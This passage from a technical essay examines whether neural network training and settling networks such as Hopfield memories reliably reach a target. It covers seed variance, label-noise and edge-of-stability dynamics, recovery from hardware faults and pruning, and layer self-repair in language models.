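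*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and found that randomly initialized models were more similar to one another (CKA of 0.864) than trained models were (0.612). The paper attributes much of the similarity to shared architecture. By this measure, training makes models less alike, so the similarity that remains afterward is not evidence of a target. Agreement between neighbours may be higher in trained models than in untrained ones, but the published comparison uses CKA instead.

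### Answers to single inputs

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023), the largest study of seed variance, reports 60,000 training runs of the same type of network on CIFAR-10 for each of several training lengths. After 64 passes through the data, average test accuracy was 94.42%. At that length, 36.2% of the networks classified one test image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If errors on the two images were independent, 21.97% of networks would get both right, and 21.83% did. Errors on nearly all other pairs of images were also close to independent.

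Changing the seed is thus somewhat like flipping a separate biased coin for each image. Earlier work that Jordan cites found that two networks disagree about as often as each makes a mistake, which would be on about 5 or 6 of every 100 images here. Summers and Dinneen found in 2021 that changing a single bit of the starting weights produces as much disagreement as changing everything random about a run. Jordan reproduced this result but found that it depends on the length of training. The result may explain why studies disagree about whether the starting weights or the data order matters more, since a tiny change to either can make a run produce a different network.

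D'Amour and co-authors (2020) called a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that score equally well on standard tests but behave differently in use. Chang and colleagues cite that paper as evidence that runs with nearly the same accuracy can differ in individual predictions and measured biases.

### Average accuracy

Independent errors largely cancel out in an average. If a fraction εᵢ of runs get image i wrong, and errors are independent, then the variance of test accuracy over n images is

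(1/n²) × the sum of εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) over all images

For Jordan's networks, this formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points, and the measured value was 0.149. The best and worst of the 60,000 runs were still 1.4 points apart, which in image classification is enough to make one method look better than another.

To find out whether the best runs were really better, Jordan split the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points. He estimates that the variance in accuracy would be about 20 times smaller on an unlimited supply of similar images than on the test set, or a standard deviation of roughly 0.03 points. Most of the apparent difference between seeds therefore comes from the limited number of test images. This holds only after enough training. After four passes, the standard deviation was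 0.56 points, against a prediction of 0.22, so some of those networks probably were better than others.

Average scores are similarly stable across seeds in larger models. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports averages of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for a language model with 3 billion weights and three seeds, although scores on a grammar test varied more. According to *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026), training was broadly stable, with a few outlier runs, for PolyPythias (2025), a set of language models of several sizes pretrained repeatedly with different seeds.

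Other averages depend heavily on the seed. Certified robustness is the share of inputs for which a proof guarantees that no small change will alter the network's answer. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) found that it had a standard deviation of 28.8 percentage points across ten seeds, compared with 0.1 for ordinary accuracy on ImageNet. Jordan also found real differences between runs when he fine-tuned the larger version of BERT, and when test images came from a different source than the training images.

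### Unfamiliar inputs

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, studied how runs with almost the same loss differ on new kinds of questions. They pretrained a small transformer with 278 different seeds on statements about geometric relations between 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. They then fine-tuned each network to give the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, either all four cities were in the Americas or none were. The test questions mixed cities from both groups.

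The final pretraining losses were all within a 5% band, and the median network answered 89% of new unmixed questions correctly. On mixed questions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Networks with lower pretraining loss tended to generalize better, but the loss accounted for only 17% of the variation.

These differences persisted, unlike the advantage of the lucky seeds in Jordan's experiment. Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the pretrained networks with 14 different data orders each. The best and worst networks kept roughly the same rank, and only borderline networks varied much. Yang and Park could not attribute success to good starting weights or a good data order alone, because pairing the starting weights from one run with the data order from another gave unpredictable results.

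They traced the differences to the representations formed in pretraining. When they trained two poor networks to imitate the internal activity of one of the best, accuracy on mixed questions rose to 28% and 27%. Training them to imitate its outputs left accuracy at 7%, even though their outputs became more like its own. Imitating internal activity also improved a weak run of Pythia-160M, a real language model, from 25.6% to 40.3% on questions that require combining two facts. Two networks can therefore agree closely on familiar text and still differ in ways that affect what they learn next.

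### Which levels have a target

The exact weights are not a target, because a tiny early difference between two copies of a network grows during training. If the order of the neurons is ignored, very wide networks may share a single target, but evidence from narrower ones suggests that they do not. After the early phase of training, a region without internal loss barriers is a target, because a run stays in its region despite new batches or moderate changes to its weights. Different seeds generally lead to different regions, so this target is specific to one run rather than shared by all runs of the training program. Whether representations count as a target depends on how their similarity is measured. The chance that a network classifies a particular image correctly is predictable, but it describes a collection of runs and is not a state that any single run reaches.

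Runs with different seeds still reliably reach low training loss and similar average accuracy on familiar inputs. But an observer who tries six levels of description and keeps the one where runs agree is choosing the target after seeing the result, much like someone who calls a satellite's crash site its target. A coarse enough description will always fit every run, because every run ends with some set of weights.

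The claim is meaningful if new runs could prove it false. Going by Jordan's results, for example, another network trained in the same way should score between about 94.0% and 94.9% on the CIFAR-10 test set, which is within three standard deviations of the average. Untrained networks score 10% on average, and almost none of them would fall in that range. A new run could also disprove a prediction that the loss will fall below a threshold set before the run.

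Networks within these targets behave very differently on other tests. All 278 of Yang and Park's runs reached nearly the same pretraining loss, but only 15 went on to answer at least 30% of the mixed questions correctly.

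## Recovery from noise, changed weights and pruning

A network's recovery from a disturbance depends first on whether it is still being trained. During training, the update rule can correct a changed weight or adjust other weights to compensate. Once the weights are frozen, only the network's activity can recover.

### Noise in the updates

The random choice of examples disturbs training at every step. In the one-weight model with desired answers 2 and 4, a learning rate of 0.1 keeps the weight moving around 3 with a standard deviation of about 0.33. A learning rate of 0.01 reduces this to 0.10. The noise widens the target but does not stop the run from reaching it. If a network can fit every example exactly, each example's gradient is zero at an exact solution, so the noise vanishes there and the run stays at whichever exact solution it reached.

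Noise in the labels doesn't vanish. Suppose the desired output of the two-weight network switches at random between 0.9 and 1.1. On each step, let

a = 2 × (learning rate) × (w1 w2 − desired output)

The step then changes the difference w1² − w2² by an exact rule:

new difference = (1 − a²) × old difference

Without label noise, the output soon becomes correct, a goes to zero and the difference stops changing. With label noise, the output is almost always wrong by about 0.1, so the difference keeps shrinking and the weights drift along the zero-loss curve towards (1, 1). With a learning rate of 0.05, a run from (2, 0) gets close to the curve in about ten steps. The difference then halves roughly every 6,000 steps, and the weights are near (1.06, 0.94) after 25,000 steps.

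*Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) proves a general version of this for networks with smooth units and a squared-error loss. The proof uses the squared length of the gradient of the network's output with respect to the weights, averaged over the training examples. A zero-error point attracts nearby runs with label noise if and only if no neighbouring zero-error point has a lower average. For the two-weight network, the average is w1² + w2², which is 4.47 at (2.06, 0.49). Among zero-error points, its minimum is 2, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

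In one experiment, small ReLU networks learned a curve through 12 points. Five runs without label noise all fitted the points, but their curves differed depending on the starting weights. Ten runs with label noise produced much simpler curves that looked alike. The loss fell quickly, but the curves took much longer to become simpler. A target set for these runs could therefore be much smaller than the set of all exact solutions.

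Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, showed that label noise acts like a penalty on the curvature of the loss. The penalty's strength is proportional to the learning rate and the noise variance, and inversely proportional to the batch size. The theorem assumes that the run starts near an exact solution and that the learning rate is safely under the stability limit described below. They note that SGD without label noise never leaves an exact solution it starts at, even if that solution generalizes poorly.

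Blanc and colleagues suggest, but did not prove, that SGD may also drift this way on ordinary data, if the data are hard to fit and keep its updates large for long enough. They note that label noise is equivalent to including each example twice, with one label slightly too high and the other slightly too low. The one-weight model's answers of 2 and 4 are likewise a noisy version of the answer 3.

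### Which solutions a learning rate allows

Noise isn't the only thing that can move a run along the low-loss set. Near a zero-loss point of the two-weight network, each step multiplies a small displacement across the curve by

1 − (learning rate) × 2(w1² + w2²)

If this factor is below −1, the weights jump back and forth across the curve, landing further away each time. A zero-loss point is therefore stable only if the learning rate is below 1/(w1² + w2²). This limit is about 0.22 at (2.06, 0.49) and 0.47 at (1.21, 0.83), so a run with a learning rate of 0.3 can settle at the second point but not at the first.

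The table shows a run with a learning rate of 0.3 that starts at (2.06, 0.49), where rounding leaves a tiny error in the output.

| Step | w1 | w2 | Loss | w1² − w2² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.06 | 0.49 | 0.0001 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 2.07 | 0.52 | 0.006 | 4.00 |
| 8 | 2.07 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 3.72 |
| 10 | 1.85 | 1.03 | 0.83 | 2.37 |
| 11 | 1.29 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 1.66 |
| 12 | 1.30 | 0.77 | 0.00002 | 1.09 |

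The loss rises almost ten-thousandfold, then falls sharply, and the weights settle near (1.30, 0.77). As the oscillation grows, a² grows, so the difference w1² − w2² shrinks. This moves the weights to a flatter part of the curve, where steps of this size are stable.

### The edge of stability

Larger networks also show this pattern. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured the loss's sharpness, which is its curvature in the direction where it curves most. If the loss were a quadratic bowl, gradient descent would diverge whenever the sharpness exceeded 2 divided by the learning rate. On the zero-loss curve of the two-weight network, the sharpness is 2(w1² + w2²), so this threshold gives the same limit as before.

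Cohen and colleagues used full-batch gradient descent, which computes the gradient over the whole training set at each step and so has no batch noise. The sharpness usually rose until it reached the limit, then stayed at or slightly above it. They trained a small network with a learning rate of 0.01, for which the limit is 200. After the sharpness crossed 200, oscillations grew for about 215 steps until the loss spiked. The run did not diverge, and the loss kept falling, though no longer at every step.

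They also lowered the learning rate in the middle of a run, which raised the limit from 200 to 300. The sharpness immediately began to rise and levelled off near the new limit. So low-loss weights with a sharpness of 250 were unstable before the change and stable afterwards. The learning rate therefore affects which weights a run can settle at, as well as how fast it reaches them.

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain the hovering as a negative feedback loop. Let η be the learning rate, x the displacement in the sharpest direction, and y the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Their simplified equations are

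new x = −(1 + ηy)x

new y = y + η(α − βx²/2)

The number α measures how fast ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and β measures how strongly the oscillation lowers it. While x is small, the sharpness rises past the limit and y becomes positive. The oscillation then grows with each step. Once x² exceeds 2α/β, the sharpness starts to fall. Eventually y becomes negative, the oscillation shrinks, and the cycle repeats. After a change of variables, the equations are approximately those that describe the rise and fall of predator and prey populations.

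On this account, gradient descent behaves as though it were minimizing the loss subject to a cap on the sharpness. The derivation assumes that only one direction is unstable at a time. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) models a run's path averaged over its oscillations. Its predictions are accurate over long runs, but the paper reports that they become less accurate at large learning rates and may fail for networks with ReLU units.

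Unlike these runs, the two-weight run ends with a sharpness of about 4.6, well below its limit of 6.7. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* that simple problems of this type often end with such a gap. Cohen and colleagues report that the sharpness under SGD with small batches depends strongly on the learning rate and batch size but does not level off at a fixed value.

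### Faults during a run

Unlike the oscillations, which come from the update rule itself, a perturbation in Flint's sense comes from outside. *Fault Tolerance in Iterative-Convergent Machine Learning* (2018) measures the effect of such a perturbation by its iteration cost, the number of extra steps needed to converge. In the square-root program, the undisturbed run comes within 0.005 of the answer after four passes and the run with the overwritten estimate after ten, so the iteration cost is six.

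Faulty hardware provides real examples, because a processor sometimes returns a wrong number without reporting an error. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) describes fine-tuning on machines with such faults. On three of them, the loss spiked mid-run but later settled, and the finished models still performed well. On another, the faults altered the gradients without visibly affecting the loss.

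Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, injected faults while pretraining language models with up to 1.3 billion weights. Some faults caused only a brief rise in the loss, while others left the weights permanently different from those of a fault-free run. Some produced the value "not a number" (NaN), which spreads because any sum or product that includes NaN is also NaN. Gradient descent can't correct a NaN weight, so a network with one is outside the basin, however good its other weights are. Altenbernd and Wiesner recommend checking for suspicious updates and recomputing those steps.

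Whether training recovers from faults depends on their frequency as well as their size. *TrainSDC* (2026) distinguishes faults whose effect on the loss fades from those that do lasting damage. Frequent faults made training diverge unless the program had protection against them. A run needs enough undisturbed steps between faults to recover.

### Pruning followed by retraining

Pruning sets some weights to zero and usually keeps them there, so further training can reduce the loss only by adjusting the remaining weights.

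Suppose a network adds the outputs of two copies of the two-weight network, so that its loss is (w1 w2 + w3 w4 − 1)². Each copy has weights 1 and 0.5, so the total output is 1, as desired. Holding w2 at zero disables the first copy, which cuts the output to 0.5 and raises the loss to 0.25. If training then continues with small steps, the second copy's weights grow to about 1.20 and 0.83, and the loss returns to zero. If w4 is also held at zero, the output is always 0 and training cannot reduce the loss.

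Han, Tran and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, removed 89% of the weights of AlexNet, an image classifier, reducing them from 61 million to 6.7 million. They removed the weights closest to zero and retrained the rest. The right answer was missing from the network's top five guesses for 19.73% of test images before pruning and 19.67% after retraining. The retraining took 173 hours, compared with 75 hours for the original training.

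Han and colleagues could reduce AlexNet to a fifth of its weights without losing accuracy by pruning once and then retraining, and to a ninth by repeating these two steps. They also recommend keeping the trained values of the surviving weights, because gradient descent does not find an equally good solution if some layers restart from random values.

To test their lottery ticket hypothesis, Frankle and Carbin (2019) pruned trained networks, reset the surviving weights to their original starting values, and trained them again. The pruned networks often matched the full ones, but did worse when they started from new random values. Such sparse networks therefore train much better from some starting points than from others.

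A pruned network also recovers better if retraining repeats part of the original training schedule. *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning* (2020) compares three ways of retraining. Fine-tuning continues from the final weights at the low learning rate used at the end of training. Weight rewinding restores both the weights and the learning rate from an earlier point. Learning-rate rewinding restores only the learning rate. Both kinds of rewinding beat fine-tuning. Since learning-rate rewinding starts from the same weights as fine-tuning, the weights alone do not determine how well a run recovers.

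### Pruned language models

Wagner, Roux and colleagues (2025), in *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression*, pruned half the weights of large language models, then repaired the models by training one block of layers at a time to reproduce the original model's internal activity. This took 2,048 samples of text, while the comparison method fine-tuned the whole model on 131,072.

| Model and repair | Accuracy | Perplexity | Repair time |
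|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, none | 56.6% | 9.14 | None |
| LLaMA-3-8B, block by block | 58.2% | 7.68 | 1.4 hours |
| LLaMA-3-8B, whole model | 58.1% | 7.70 | 19 hours |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, none | 59.6% | 16.01 | None |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, block by block | 64.2% | 8.93 | 1.5 hours |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, whole model | 64.0% | 8.89 | 196 hours |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The method that uses less compute did as well as the other, but it needs a copy of the undamaged model, which an ordinary training run would not have.

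Recovery after pruning is hard to distinguish from learning from scratch, since training usually reaches low loss from random weights too. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Small LLMs*. They trained an 8-billion-weight model on 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), pruned it by half, and retrained it on 50 billion more. They then trained models with the pruned model's size and shape from random weights, either on the same 50 billion tokens or on all 250 billion. The table shows average accuracy on eight tests, in percent.

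| Method | What it removes | Random start, 50 billion tokens | Pruned and retrained | Random start, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron-depth | Whole layers | 60.7 | 64.4 | 66.2 |
| Minitron-width | Channels | 59.9 | 66.3 | 67.5 |
| FLAP | Channels | 57.7 | 66.5 | 65.1 |
| Wanda | Individual weights | 61.6 | 68.1 | 67.2 |

Pruned models always beat models trained from random weights on the same 50 billion tokens, so the surviving weights had kept something useful. With the full 250 billion tokens, models trained from random weights overtook those pruned with either Minitron method, but not those pruned with Wanda. Xu and colleagues conclude that pruning individual weights preserves knowledge that extra data can't fully replace, while coarser pruning does not. FLAP only partly fits this conclusion, because it removes channels and its models still beat those trained from random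 weights.

The head start over random weights shrank as pruning removed more of the model, and it nearly vanished at 81%. Retraining still lowers the loss of a model pruned this heavily, but that is hardly evidence of recovery, because random weights do about as well.

How complete a recovery looks also depends on what researchers measure. According to *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026), fine-tuning restored much of the accuracy that pruned language models had lost on mathematics and programming. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) reports that pruned models tend to repeat words or phrases, that simple fine-tuning recovers only some of the lost knowledge, and that the repetition still needs a separate remedy.

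### When more training does not repair the damage

Temporary changes to the training data can have lasting effects. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Achille and co-authors blurred a network's training images for a while and then switched to sharp ones. Blurring early in training lowered the network's final accuracy. The network was most sensitive to blurring at around 30 passes through the data, and blurring much later had little or no effect. Turning the images upside down or permuting the labels early in training did no lasting harm.

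The learning rate may have fallen too far by the time the images became sharp, but that can't be the only cause of the damage, because a network trained on handwritten digits at a fixed learning rate showed a similar trend. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) gave networks 180 further passes through the data after removing the blur from one of their two inputs. The damage persisted, and it was worse in deeper networks.

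Training on good data can also hurt a network's later learning. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019), Ash and Adams trained a network on part of a dataset and then continued on all of it. This network did worse on test images than one trained on all the data from new random weights, although both reached a similar training loss. A run can thus return to the target set defined by training loss but miss a target defined by test accuracy.

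Their remedy is to perturb the weights deliberately. As *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022) summarizes it, the new weights are

λ × (old weights) + γ × (new random weights)

where λ and γ are between 0 and 1. Shrinking would help the cat-and-dog classifier, for example. Multiplying its weights (100, −90) by 0.01 leaves every label unchanged but cuts the steps it needs to label the test cat correctly from about 10^42 to 15.

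Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on long sequences of tasks. With standard methods, the networks gradually became worse at learning new tasks until they did no better than a shallow network. Continually resetting a small fraction of little-used units to random values prevented this decline.

Larger networks may only delay the loss of plasticity. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) studied transformers with 5 million to 314 million weights, excluding token embeddings. The loss began later in larger models, but doubling the size less than doubled the delay. The loss also occurred when the mixture of training languages stayed constant, so changing tasks are not the only cause.

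These results qualify the claim that training has a broad basin. Random initial weights are good starting points for many tasks, but long training on one task can produce weights that are a poor starting point for the next. A network can therefore become less robust to a change of data as it trains, even while its loss on the current data is low.

### Removing weights from a frozen network

Han and colleagues could remove about half of AlexNet's weights without losing accuracy, even without retraining. The pruned network was still in the target set, but no process had brought it back there, so in this respect it is like Flint's rock in a box.

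A second disturbance can distinguish this tolerance from recovery. Suppose ten hidden units each add 1 to a classifier's score for "cat", and the classifier answers "cat" if the score is above 5. Removing three units lowers the score to 7, and the answer stays the same. Removing two more lowers it to 5, and the answer changes. Training between the two cuts could raise the contributions of the seven remaining units and restore the margin. A frozen network withstands the first cut because it has redundant units, but the damage from successive cuts adds up.

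Some frozen networks have less spare capacity than their size suggests. Wagner and colleagues explain that in large language models a few internal signals are much stronger than the rest. A small weight that multiplies one of these signals can matter a great deal, so removing weights by size alone can cause large errors. Wanda, the method they used for the models in the table above, scores each weight by its size times the typical strength of its input.

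A network can tolerate the loss of half its weights and still fail when it loses a particular one. Yu and co-authors (2024) found that setting a single weight to zero could leave a language model unable to produce sensible text. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed this in two versions of the open model OLMo, with about 1 billion and 7 billion weights, but did not find such weights in every model it tested. Removing the largest weights had no effect, so critical weights cannot be identified by size and have to be found from the unusually strong activity they produce.

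### Compensation by later layers

The activity inside a frozen network changes from layer to layer, so later layers might correct a disturbance in an earlier one. Researchers test this by ablation, replacing a component's output with zero or with its output on another input. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated single attention layers, which pass information between words, while language models recalled facts. Another layer often compensated for part of the loss. This occurred even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables units during training and might have taught a network to work around missing parts.

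McGrath and colleagues also found that some late layers normally reduce the score of the most likely next word. Suppose the early layers add 2 to the score of the right word, an attention layer adds 4, and a late layer then subtracts half of the total, leaving a final score of 3. Without the attention layer, the late layer subtracts only 1, and the final score is 1. Removing the attention layer's contribution of 4 lowers the final score by only 2, even though the late layer follows the same rule in both cases.

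In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda found that this compensation, which they call self-repair, is incomplete and varies greatly between inputs. They traced part of self-repair to neurons that normally erase some of a component's contribution and erase less when the component is missing. Another part comes from layer normalization, which rescales a network's activity to a standard size. Suppose two components contribute activity of 3 and 4 in perpendicular directions. Their combined length is 5, so rescaling to length 1 reduces the contributions to 0.6 and 0.8. If the second component is missing, the first is rescaled to 1 instead of 0.6, so its influence grows by two-thirds.

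In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that each later unit responds to any change in an earlier signal by a fixed proportion, and that self-repair is this same response rather than a reaction to damage. They treat an ablation as just one possible size of change. They tested models from four families on a task about judging facts, and 68 of the 81 later units or directions they examined followed this rule. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) also reports that layers correct one another during ordinary processing, without any ablation.

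Flint's definition requires a system to return to its target, but not to detect damage, since a ball rolls back down its valley without detecting anything. In the worked example, the late layer halves the disturbance, but the score still ends at 1, not 3. The pass ends before anything can repeat this partial correction.

Recovery also depends on where the damage occurs. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) skipped, repeated or swapped layers in networks that make predictions from tables of data. The accuracy of intermediate predictions often fell sharply and then recovered over the following layers. In one of the networks, TabPFN(2.5), damage to the earliest layers usually persisted to the end, even though it had the most layers after it that could correct it.

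### Which changes the two systems correct

If the target is low training loss, the system is robust to many changes in its weights while training runs. It usually recovers from isolated faults, and it can recover from the removal of most of its weights if retraining lasts long enough. It is less robust to prolonged changes in the data, frequent faults and values that arithmetic can't correct. Changing the learning rate can alter which low-loss weights are stable, so it may move the target as well as disturb the run. Test accuracy and the ability to learn new tasks recover less reliably than training loss.

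A frozen network is not robust to changed weights in Flint's sense, even if it is highly redundant. In some models, the network's activity is partly robust because later layers can reduce the effect of an earlier disturbance. The evidence from single passes mostly shows disturbances shrinking, which is a weaker property than convergence to a target.

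## Hopfield networks and other networks that run by settling

An ordinary pass through a frozen network ends after the last layer, so any correction happens at most once. Some networks instead apply the same rule to their own activity repeatedly until it settles. Their weights stay fixed, so the configuration space is the set of possible activity patterns, and a perturbation is a change to the activity during a run.

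### Storing one pattern in six units

*Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) described a memory that works this way. Every unit connects to every other unit and has one of two values. Hopfield used 0 and 1, but the arithmetic is simpler with −1 and +1.

To store a pattern, a program sets the weight between two units to +1 if their values in the pattern are equal and to −1 if they differ. To store several patterns, it adds together the weights that each pattern would give. This is a Hebbian rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that connections between neurons strengthen when the neurons are active together.

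To run the network, the program picks a unit i at random and adds up its input from the others:

hᵢ = sum over j of Wᵢⱼ sⱼ

Here sⱼ is the value of unit j and Wᵢⱼ is the weight between units i and j. Unit i becomes +1 if the input is positive and −1 if it is negative, and keeps its value if the input is zero. The program then picks another unit. Hopfield defined an energy for each state of the network:

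E = −½ sᵀWs

The energy is minus the sum, over all pairs of units, of the pair's weight times the two units' values. The pairs that include unit i contribute −sᵢhᵢ. Updating unit i gives sᵢ the same sign as hᵢ, which minimizes this contribution and leaves all other pairs unchanged. So no update raises the energy, and every flip lowers it. Since the network has finitely many states, its units must eventually stop flipping.

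Suppose a network of six units stores one pattern, (1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1). Flipping the first and fourth units raises the energy from −15 to +1. If the program updates the first unit next, its input is 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so it returns to +1 and the energy falls to −5. The fourth unit's input is then −5, so it returns to −1 and the energy is −15 again. The table covers all 64 states.

| Units flipped | States | Energy | Where the network settles |
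|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −15 | The pattern |
| 1 | 6 | −5 | The pattern |
| 2 | 15 | +1 | The pattern |
| 3 | 20 | +3 | The pattern or its negation |
| 4 | 15 | +1 | The negation |
| 5 | 6 | −5 | The negation |
| 6 | 1 | −15 | The negation |

Flipping every unit leaves the product of every pair unchanged, so the negated pattern is as stable as the original. When three units are flipped from the pattern, every unit's input opposes its current value, and the outcome depends on which unit the program updates first. Of the 64 states, 22 are certain to reach the target set if it contains only the pattern, and all 64 are certain to reach it if it also contains the negation.

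The guarantee that energy never rises requires each weight to be the same in both directions. Hopfield also simulated networks of 30 units with random weights that differed in the two directions. These networks usually reached a stable state, though some alternated between two states or wandered within a small region. In 50 trials with one such set of weights, every run ended in one of two or three states. A network can therefore converge on a few states without storing anything, and the storage rule only determines which states those are.

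### The capacity limit

Stored patterns interfere with each other. Suppose a network of 1,000 units stores 138 random patterns and starts at one of them. That pattern contributes 999 to each unit's input, in the direction that keeps the unit as it is. The other 137 together contribute a random amount with a standard deviation of about 370. This flips roughly one unit in 300, and each flipped unit then weakens the input that keeps the other units in their correct states.

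Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, calculated how many patterns a very large network can store before recall fails. Up to about 0.138 patterns per unit, each stored pattern has a stable state near it that differs from it in at most about 1.5% of units. Above that limit, these states disappear. Recall without any errors requires fewer than N/(2 ln N) patterns, where N is the number of units, or about 72 patterns for 1,000 units. The 0.138 figure comes from a non-rigorous method from physics, and later proofs of the same behaviour give smaller values.

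Hopfield had estimated a limit of about 0.15 from simulations. He also tested recovery with 30 units and five patterns. When a run started within five flips of a stored pattern, it reached the nearest one more than 90% of the time. At 12 flips, this fell to 20%. From random starts, about 85% of runs ended at a stored pattern or its negation, 5% ended very near one, and 10% ended at stable states with no obvious meaning.

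Such unintended stable states are called spurious attractors. One kind is a mixture of three stored patterns. Each unit has the majority value among the three, so the mixture matches each pattern on about 75% of units. According to Amit and colleagues, these mixtures are stable only below about 0.03 stored patterns per unit, so storing fewer patterns can add unwanted attractors. Another kind, the spin-glass states, resembles no stored pattern.

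When a Hopfield network stores between about 0.051 and 0.138 patterns per unit, its spin-glass states have lower energy than the stored patterns. A network that recalls a pattern correctly in this range has stopped well above the lowest energy, and a better minimizer would reach a spin-glass state instead of the pattern. The energy function explains why the network settles, but identifying its target set still requires finding out where runs end.

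### Steeper energies

Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, raised the capacity by changing the energy to

E = −(sum over stored patterns of F(overlap))

The overlap is the number of units that match the pattern minus the number that don't. The original network corresponds to F(x) = x². With 100 units, a perfect match has an overlap of 100, and an unrelated pattern typically has an overlap of about 10. Squaring makes the match count 100 times as much as the unrelated pattern. The fourth power makes it count 10,000 times as much, so it takes many more unrelated patterns to outweigh the match.

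If F(x) = xⁿ, the capacity grows as Nⁿ⁻¹. For 100 units, the formula for error-free recall gives about 11 patterns when n = 2, 360 when n = 3 and 7,200 when n = 4.

Their smallest example uses three units to store the four lines of the truth table for "exclusive or", where the third unit should be +1 only if the first two differ. With squares, all eight states have an energy of −12, so the network doesn't settle toward any of them. With cubes, the four correct states have an energy of −24 and the other four have +24. If the first two units are then held fixed, the third settles on the right answer.

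Demircigil, Heusel and colleagues (2017), in *On a Model of Associative Memory with Huge Storage Capacity*, used F(x) = eˣ and proved that the capacity grows exponentially with the number of units. They also showed that this does not shrink the basins to nothing. The network can repair errors in a fixed fraction of its units, updating each unit once, but the more errors it must repair, the fewer patterns it can hold. The theorem is about very large networks. Putting 100 units into its bound gives a rough idea of the trade-off:

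| Share of units wrong at the start | Patterns the bound allows |
|---|---|
| Almost none | 10¹⁵ |
| 10% | 10⁸ |
| 25% | 700 |

The number of units understates what this capacity requires, because each update compares the state with every stored pattern. In a version built from ordinary pairwise connections, extra "hidden" units make these comparisons. *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (2026) notes that the number of patterns the earlier design of this kind could store grew at most in proportion to the number of hidden units. It proposes a design whose capacity grows exponentially with the number of hidden units, and in which every combination of hidden values is a stable state.

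### Why one attention step is not settling

In *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020), Ramsauer and co-authors extended the exponential energy to units with continuous values. Their update rule is

new state = X softmax(β Xᵀ × state)

The columns of X are the stored patterns. The softmax function turns the overlaps into positive weights that add up to 1, so the new state is a weighted average of the stored patterns. β controls how strongly the largest overlap dominates. Transformers use the same formula for attention, with a query in place of the state and keys in place of the patterns. *Self-Attention Based Semantic Decomposition in Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2024) describes the two as equivalent after "some minor adjustments".

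With a single unit and two stored patterns, +1 and −1, the rule reduces to

new state = tanh(β × state)

| β | Start | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 5 steps | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.964 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.380 | 0.641 | 0.954 | 0.958 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.006 | 0 |

At β = 10, one step nearly completes the retrieval, as Ramsauer and co-authors proved for patterns that are far enough apart. At β = 0.5, the patterns are too close together to tell apart, so the state settles at their average. *History Compression via Language Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the same effect in larger memories, where a state can settle near the mean of several similar patterns.

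Attention's formula would settle if a program repeated it with fixed keys, but an ordinary transformer layer applies it only once. The layer then multiplies the result by another matrix, so its output is generally not one of the patterns it compared with the query. The next layer computes new keys with its own weights. At β = 10, changing the query from 0.2 to 0.3 changes the formula's result from 0.964 to 0.995, so the step shrinks a disturbance that comes before it. But if someone overwrites the output, no second application of the same rule restores it.

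Dense associative memories can also run without settling. Krotov and Hopfield trained one with 2,000 memories by backpropagation to classify handwritten digits. To classify an image, they held it fixed and updated the ten label units once. They point out that this is equivalent to an ordinary network with one hidden layer, so whether such a network meets Flint's definition depends on both its weights and how a program runs it.

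### Learning an energy

The Hebbian rule computes weights directly from the patterns, but gradient descent can also place attractors. *Robust exponential memory in Hopfield networks* trains a Hopfield network's weights by descending a convex objective called probability flow. The trained networks store exponentially many patterns robustly, even when trained on very few of them. The limit of 0.138 applies to random patterns stored with the Hebbian rule, so this result doesn't contradict it.

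Energy-based models replace Hopfield's formula with a neural network that takes a candidate, such as an image, and computes its energy. Training typically lowers the energy of real examples and raises that of candidates the model produces itself. To generate an image, a program starts from random pixels and repeats

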